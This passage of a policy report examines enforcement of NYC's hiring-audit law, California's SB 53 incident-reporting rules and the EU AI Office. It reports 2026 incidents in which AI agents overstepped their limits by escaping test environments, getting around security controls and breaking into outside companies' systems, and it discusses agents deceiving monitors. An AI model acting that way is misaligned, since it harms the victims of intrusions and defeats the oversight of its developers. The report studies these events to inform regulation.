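and the ratio for men is 1. US agencies have long used a rule of thumb, called the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

When a tool gives applicants scores instead of a yes or no, as many do, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), of the audit firm Holistic AI, argued in their paper *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if a tool scores 100 men and 100 women and 50 of each are above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, no woman gets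 an interview.

The ratio also cannot show whether a tool measures what it should. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tested an AI interview app by answering only in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. A tool that misjudged every group in the same way would have a perfect impact ratio. A low ratio also does not prove that the software is at fault, because the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. An investigator would have to compare similarly qualified applicants to find out.

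The required audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled its first case on algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under the New York law would not have tested for this. Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unstable. This often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

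In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in all, and found that the data were often poor. The rules let an auditor pool results from several employers that use the same tool. A published audit may therefore contain little or no data from the employer that posted it, and that employer may have set a different passing score from the others. The rules also allow test data when there is too little real data. Some audits used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how a tool treats real people.

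Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for at least some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the gap could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants did not answer, then the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The extremes assume that all the applicants with missing data belong to the group and that the tool either rejected or selected all of them. If 100 more applicants in the earlier example had not stated their sex, the selection rate for women could be as low as 60/300 (20%) or as high as 160/300 (53%). With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.4 to 1.07.

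Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share was 28%, which is still too high for a published ratio above 0.8 to count as clearance.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The employers were mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for employers such as shops and warehouses. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

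The study found no public audit for about 95% of these employers, but it could not show that any of them had broken the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have used one without giving it enough weight in their decisions for the law to apply. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies and need not disclose their decision, so an outsider cannot distinguish these cases from violations. An employer may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the researchers could not find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

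Some employers probably did withhold audits. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The law gives employers a reason to withhold audits, because people suing for discrimination can use a low published impact ratio as evidence, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. This could be because employers published mainly the good results, or because the tools treated most groups similarly.

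In the later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier, more favourable-looking finding because each audit reports many ratios, so one low figure is not unusual.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

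The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public information line, and posing as complainants. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and the department's website did not clearly explain how to file one.

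The department had done one review that did not depend on complaints. It examined 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence, and how the companies had posted the results. The Comptroller did not establish that all 17 were actual violations, but the large difference suggests the department's check was superficial.

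The sample also left out the companies most likely to be breaking the law, those that used a tool without any audit. It came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed only companies with published audits.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, the department's commissioner at the time, told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The administration that passed the law had given the department no new resources to make up for this.

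That explains only part of the failure. The department had arranged for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and had a written enforcement workbook, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. It also neglected work that needs no knowledge of AI, such as routinely checking whether employers had renewed their audits each year. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 audit reports they had for 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, but the department could have asked them whether they had.

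The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and that it had to rely mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, closer checks of published audits, regular use of the city's technologists, and demonstrations of the tools where needed. But it declined to study why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

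### Why so few people complain

Two complaints in two years are weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, so the refusal to study why there were so few is hard to defend. Even with a working hotline, few applicants would have had anything to report.

An applicant first has to know that software was involved, and the employer is the one supposed to tell them. A company that skips the audit is unlikely to send a notice that draws attention to the tool. Applicants who do know about the tool still see only their own result. In the example above, the tool rejected 140 of 200 women, but would have rejected only 100 at the men's selection rate. If the women were as well qualified as the men, 40 of them missed the next round because of the disparity, but none of the 140 can tell whether she was one of the 40.

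Complaints work better when the victim can see the harm, as with an unpaid wage or a hidden fee. For hiring tools, the regulator has to look for violations itself. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it did, and the review of 32 companies shows that the department could at least begin investigating without a complaint. The Comptroller suggested using discrimination cases and complaints at federal agencies as leads. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place. That would make late and missing renewals easy to spot. To find employers that have never filed, the city would also need to ask companies whether they use a tool and how much weight they give it, and check some of the answers.

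### Changes since the audit

The department is better equipped than it was when the Comptroller examined it. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division for data-heavy investigations, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The new staff will have to split their time between hiring tools and problems that produce complaints more readily, including personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

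The City Council ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees in *Local Law 25 of 2026*. A bill introduced in May by Council Member Julie Won would go further by creating an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement, but it could not issue fines. A working portal would fix the misrouted calls, but applicants would still have little to report.

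Even with better enforcement, the law would set no passing score. A low ratio has consequences only if someone uses it in a discrimination case, usually under the doctrine of disparate impact. This doctrine restricts practices that exclude one group more than others without measuring what the job requires, even if the employer meant no harm. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. The doctrine remains part of the Civil Rights Act, but employers have less to fear from a bad audit if federal officials are unlikely to act on it.

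Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the different rules two states have chosen. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 but no audits, but it will let courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, whereas in New York City publishing an honest audit may mainly help people who want to sue the employer.

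## California's frontier AI law and the agent incidents of 2026

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable general AI models, known as frontier models, to report their worst failures to the state, whereas New York City mostly waited for job applicants to complain about hiring software. That summer, AI agents run by OpenAI left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. It is unclear whether SB 53 required any of these companies to tell the state, because most of its definition of a reportable incident applies only after someone has died or been injured.

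### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Critics objected that it would create new liability for harm caused by AI and require developers to include a way to shut down their models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom then commissioned the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and SB 53 follows the report's approach. Companies design their own safety practices, but they must publish them and disclose enough information for others to check them.

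The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A chip that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take nearly four months. Anyone who trains a model of this size is a frontier developer, and is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

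Computing power is easy to define but only a rough guide to danger. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. SB 53 has the same limitation. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether it covers a particular model, because developers often keep their training figures secret.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so a company that promises less can comply more easily. Every three months, or on another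 reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, so the office might learn of an emergency from another agency, or later from the company.

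The report can be very short. The official form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and must ask whether it involved internal use. The act doesn't require the developer to preserve or attach logs, name the model version or explain the cause.

Reports are exempt from the state's public records law because the legislature thought publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. The office can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, it must write a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, with the companies' names removed and the incidents grouped together. Only a few companies train models this large, so a summary detailed enough to teach other developers much could reveal which company it describes.

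The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, misleads the public about its safety practices or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

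### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Illinois' governor signed that state's law in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. The figures for New York and Illinois below come mostly from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, another think tank.

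| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
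| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

The yearly audit may be the most useful difference. Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that independent auditors will examine developers' safety practices. An auditor who reads a company's internal records could find an incident the company had decided not to report. An employee in California might reveal such an incident, but New York's act itself would not protect an employee who did so, because legislators removed whistleblower protection from an early version.

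### What happened in the summer of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI published a statement describing the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident during a model evaluation. A California State Assembly hearing paper cites the statement. Goli Mahdavi, a partner at the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, told Newsweek that hundreds of agents had coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure (*California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

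Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its Claude models were working on cybersecurity tests that the instructions described as simulations. But a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

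Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). By November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

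At least part of the problem was therefore common to several developers, whose test environments did not keep agents away from real systems. A regulator that learned of the first failure promptly could have asked every other developer to check its own tests, and they could have answered without revealing trade secrets.

Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, so outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed one, or when the state first heard of the break-in, unless a company or the state volunteers the information. In December 2026, the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had met the threshold for a report. Much of what people know about the incidents comes from the companies' voluntary disclosures, according to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform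 Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, one of which depends on the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Under that definition, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

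| Critical safety incident | Harm required | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or changing or stealing them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Disputable; probably more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The right kind of conduct, but no known harm on that scale |
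| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no known injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | None, but catastrophic risk must be materially higher | Depends on what the agents did |

Under the first clause, even the theft of a frontier model's parameters is not reportable until somebody is hurt. The act's whistleblower section defines the same term more broadly, so that theft also counts if it damages property. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

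The second clause is ambiguous about what it means for a catastrophic risk to materialise. An unsupervised cyberattack by agents that had evaded their developer's control fits the act's description of dangerous conduct very well. On the natural reading, though, the catastrophe itself has to happen. Investigation and repair costs are unlikely to approach $1 billion in property damage, and the act excludes any fall in a company's share price. A lawyer could also argue that the break-in carried a foreseeable risk of catastrophe, and that any harm it caused, however small, resulted from that risk materialising. This reading seems strained, but it would make the clause much more useful.

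OpenAI lost control of its agents, as the third clause describes, but the incident falls outside the clause only because there is no known death or bodily injury. One injured person would have been enough, since the threshold of 50 people does not apply to this clause.

The remaining clause, the fourth, is the only one that can apply when nobody has been harmed. It requires that the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. Agents that disguise their activity from a monitor probably meet this condition, while agents that simply find a gap in the barrier probably don't. Going by Anthropic's account, its own four incidents probably don't meet it either.

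The clause also excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation, but a test of hacking skill is designed to make a model hack the target the testers chose, not deceive the testers. If the agents deceived the testers, the exclusion arguably doesn't apply.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer's own staff are the first to judge whether agents that break into one company could plausibly do something far worse. If the developer decides in good faith that they could not, it files no report, and the state has no facts with which to disagree. Makers of medical devices have similar discretion over whether an injury is reportable. Hugging Face could have reported the break-in as a member of the public, but the office may choose whether to review such reports.

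The legislature deliberately narrowed the definition with late amendments that limited some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. There was a reasonable case for some narrowing, because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests every day, and an office that received a report of each would soon stop reading them. But the amendments made no distinction between bad behaviour within a test and agents leaving a test to break into a stranger's computers. In the narrowed categories, SB 53 does not require developers to report dangerous behaviour unless it causes harm.

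The definition also weakens the law's whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects a safety employee who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the company had no duty to report the break-in, its silence was not a violation. An employee who reported the break-in would have to rely on the catastrophic-risk provision or on an older, more general whistleblower law.

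The state's yearly review may not fix any of this. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large developer, but the legislature did not ask it to review the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but late amendments removed that power, according to the California State Assembly.

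### The Office of Emergency Services

The office that receives the reports coordinates California's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. It runs a 24-hour warning centre and houses the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, so it is a sensible place to call about an attack in progress. Its cybersecurity analysts can help contain a break-in and warn others who might be exposed, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent.

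Finding the root cause of the Hugging Face incident, however, would require other skills. Machine-learning specialists, with the developer's cooperation, would need to determine whether the agents misunderstood the limits of the test or recognised and ignored them, and whether training rewarded the agents for finishing the task by any means. SB 53 sets no staffing level or separate budget for this work. The office does employ at least one person who has studied the law closely, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53.

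Even with more staff, the office would have few means of investigating incidents. SB 53 requires it to review developers' incident reports, but the act itself gives it no power to demand logs, inspect a test environment or order a repair. The attorney general can sue a developer, but a lawsuit over a missing report is a slow way to find out why an agent misbehaved.

*Trust but Verify* treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Sorting matters because most emergency services rank calls by how many people are hurt, and that rule would have put the Hugging Face break-in near the bottom. The paper also concludes that the state needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

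The office would do better to ask first whether the event is still going on, then whether other developers have the same weakness, and then how bad the next occurrence could be. The summer's incidents would rank high on the last two counts. Sorting cases this way requires someone with technical knowledge before the office has decided whether a case deserves an expert's time. It also requires more than a short and plain statement. At a minimum, the office would have to know which model was involved, what access it had, which safeguard failed and whether the developer still has the logs.

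The number of reports should be manageable. If companies reported 60 incidents of this kind in six months, or two to three a week, a handful of specialists could read each report carefully, though they could not investigate every incident. If the state also required companies to report every blocked attempt, the total could rise into the thousands, but automatic counts would be enough for those.

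### Newsom's new recommendations and AB 1

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency responded with a report in November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The report recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, widen incident reporting and require companies to have a verified plan for shutting down their models. The state would be able to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. Newsom had also told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, two new laws on independent AI auditors and verifiers.

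This was a rapid change of direction. A CSIS analysis covering the period up to June 2026 had found that shutdown requirements no longer had significant support and that none of the newer state bills it examined contained one.

Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), the ASSURE Act, on December 7. It would change SB 53 considerably:

| | SB 53 now | AB 1 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury |
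| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | One hour |
| Loss of control like that of summer 2026 | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Emergency orders by the Office of Emergency Services | None | Contain an incident, or disclose information about it |

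AB 1 would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. The legislature will start work on the bill in January 2027.

Press coverage, such as La's *Is one death from AI too many?* (2026), has concentrated on the threshold of one death. The change to the definition of a critical safety incident matters more for incident reporting. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so a threshold of one would not have made it reportable either. Bauer-Kahan's bill separately adds loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 to the definition. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) also reports that the bill would require companies to disclose such incidents.

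The lower threshold would mainly change what developers have to assess before they use or release a model. Sixty incidents that each killed one person would not meet the current definition, which requires more than 50 casualties in one incident. Under AB 1, the risk of a single such death could count. But a threshold of one is hard to apply to a popular product. If a model carries out 10 million tasks a day and one task in a billion leads to a serious injury, someone will be seriously injured about every 100 days. No developer could run enough tests to rule out a risk that small.

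Much therefore depends on whether lawmakers keep the current list of dangerous conduct. If they do, a developer would have the demanding but clear task of assessing the chance that its model kills or seriously injures someone by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out an unsupervised attack or crime, or evading control. Without the list, nearly every widely used model would count as a catastrophic risk, and the label would no longer help anyone decide which models need the most attention.

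A 24-hour deadline makes sense when an agent has entered someone else's systems. The victim needs to know quickly, other developers may have the same fault, and investigators need the logs before somebody deletes them. The drawback, as with the old one-day rule for robotaxi crashes, is that early reports will be incomplete and sometimes wrong. California could accept a brief alert on the first day and require a fuller account of the cause some weeks later. SB 53 allows but does not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more.

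A report filed under the one-hour deadline can only raise the alarm. A developer that discovers an attack on a hospital will not know the cause by then, but it can say which systems are affected and whom to call. Unlike most AI regulators, the Office of Emergency Services already has staff on duty at night.

Emergency orders would give the office powers it lacks today. The power to make a developer disclose information about an incident may prove more useful than the power to stop a model, because the office could ask for the logs and check the company's explanation against them. But the office would first have to know that something had happened, and the logs would have to exist.

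Orders to suspend a model's training, use or release would require much more judgement. Suspending a model that thousands of businesses use could interrupt medical records, customer service and software that nobody had linked to the incident, whereas stopping a test that has gone wrong inconveniences the developer. The office would need to know who depends on the model, whether a narrower restriction would work, and whether the danger would continue because copies are running elsewhere. Few agencies could answer those questions within hours, and an office that has never practised might hesitate for too long or shut down far more than necessary.

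### Objections and replies

Opponents of state AI laws most often object that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and that a single federal law should override them. Thierer, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, said California and New York should not dictate policy for the whole country. He argued that if a large state sets the strictest rule, companies everywhere have to follow it, and other states lose the chance to try something else.

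The argument has some force for detailed rules on how to build a model, since a developer can't easily train one version for California and another for New York. It is weaker for incident reports, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar and a company that meets the shortest deadline can send much the same facts to all three states. CSIS concludes that the states are useful test beds for a future federal law.

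SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. This would spare companies some duplication, but the federal rule need not require any report to California, so the state could end up depending on the federal government to share the information. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further and override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. If enacted as written, it could conflict with some of California's proposals on testing and controlling models, according to Newsweek.

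Another objection is that detailed rules will soon be outdated. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. SB 53's supporters made the same case in 2025. But transparency is only useful if the important events are reported, and the law's narrow definition of an incident prevents that. Extending the definition to cover loss of control without injury would fit AEI's approach. Baseline standards and shutdown orders go beyond transparency, so they need a separate justification.

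Safety advocates answer that the events of 2026 provide one. Andrew Doris of Secure AI Project, which sponsors AB 1, said SB 53 "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe", according to Lost Coast Outpost. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, said the risks had become much more tangible since 2024. Some in the industry now see a need for new rules too. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that governments would need to define the safe limits of AI development in law during 2027, and Microsoft has called for stronger capacity to respond to incidents.

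The incidents are a stronger argument for wider reporting than for a shutdown power. They show that agents can get out of tests at several leading companies, and that California's law may not require anyone to report this to the state. It is harder to judge whether a state shutdown order would have helped, because that depends on how quickly each developer noticed and stopped its own agents. A confidential report within a day, with the logs attached, would at least let the Office of Emergency Services find out how quickly they did.

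## The EU AI Office and its first months of enforcement

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand a developer's records and test its models. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services neither power. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to order providers of general-purpose AI models to correct problems, and the Commission can fine those that refuse. By early December, the AI Office's only known formal step was to send companies questions. It has about 40 people to oversee the most advanced models. Lawyers disagree about whether its powers apply to a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it.

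### Who enforces the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build many products on it. An AI system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities in the 27 member states supervise most systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office also supervises systems whose provider made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

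Central enforcement should avoid a problem the EU has had with its privacy law, which national authorities enforce. Critics say some of those authorities have too little money and apply the rules inconsistently, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, help with weapons or loss of human control. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most providers have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, with Meta the best-known exception.

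### From questions to a recall

The Office still prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", even though it can now compel answers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These talks need no legal power.

If talks are not enough, the Office can formally demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance. It may also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

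If documents leave doubts, the Office can evaluate the model. It can demand access through a software interface or other technical means, including the source code. These powers go further than NHTSA's request to Waymo, which did not include software that investigators could run. Before August, the Commission relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. A spokesperson said OpenAI had offered access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO.

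A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports this work. The panel can issue a formal alert about a systemic risk, which allows the Office to start an evaluation. The Office can also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. The panel partly makes up for the Office's small staff, but it had only recently held its first meeting when the powers took effect.

If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply or to reduce the risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A recall would work fairly well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but nobody could retrieve the copies of a model that users had already downloaded. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. This could fix the problem faster than a long legal fight, provided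 the Office has the staff to check that the provider keeps its commitments.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Christoph says the limit is 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 of the act applies the 3% limit to them as well. With a 1% limit, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper to refuse an inspection.

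### Two duties to report incidents

Under Article 55, a company whose model carries systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce it. In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where the incident happened.

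Article 55 sets no number of days, but the code of practice does:

| What happened | Models with systemic risk, under the code | High-risk systems, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |

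Incident reports under the code must contain much more than the "short and plain statement" that California requires. A provider must describe the chain of events, identify the model and analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also keep its records of the incident for at least five years. If providers do all this, the Office will have most of what it needs to check their explanations.

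Article 73 also lets a provider send an incomplete first report and finish it later. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action (Taylor Wessing, 2025), which leaves the investigation to the company whose product failed.

Providers of high-risk systems were due to start reporting in August 2026, but in July an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover apply from 2 August 2028. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives these dates. The postponement in effect delays the reporting duty too, because that duty applies only to high-risk systems.

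Both duties depend on what counts as a serious incident. The act's definition (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025) covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to any harm in the table except the cybersecurity breach, which comes from the code. One serious injury is enough, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 casualties. But some harm must occur, so a near miss alone is not reportable.

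### What the Office has done

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August 2026. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, it asked how companies protect their models from security threats, allow independent outside testing and monitor models after release. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission also pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data.

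Christoph suggested in May that the Office begin with routine requests, because they would reveal gaps before companies came to accept those gaps. New York City's consumer department never sent employers a comparable set of questions about hiring tools. The EU's requests are only a start, though, since a company can describe a monitoring system that sounds good but works poorly.

The Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests to AI companies covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. These are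 almost the same subjects as in August, so it is unclear how much the Office has asked about the incidents themselves.

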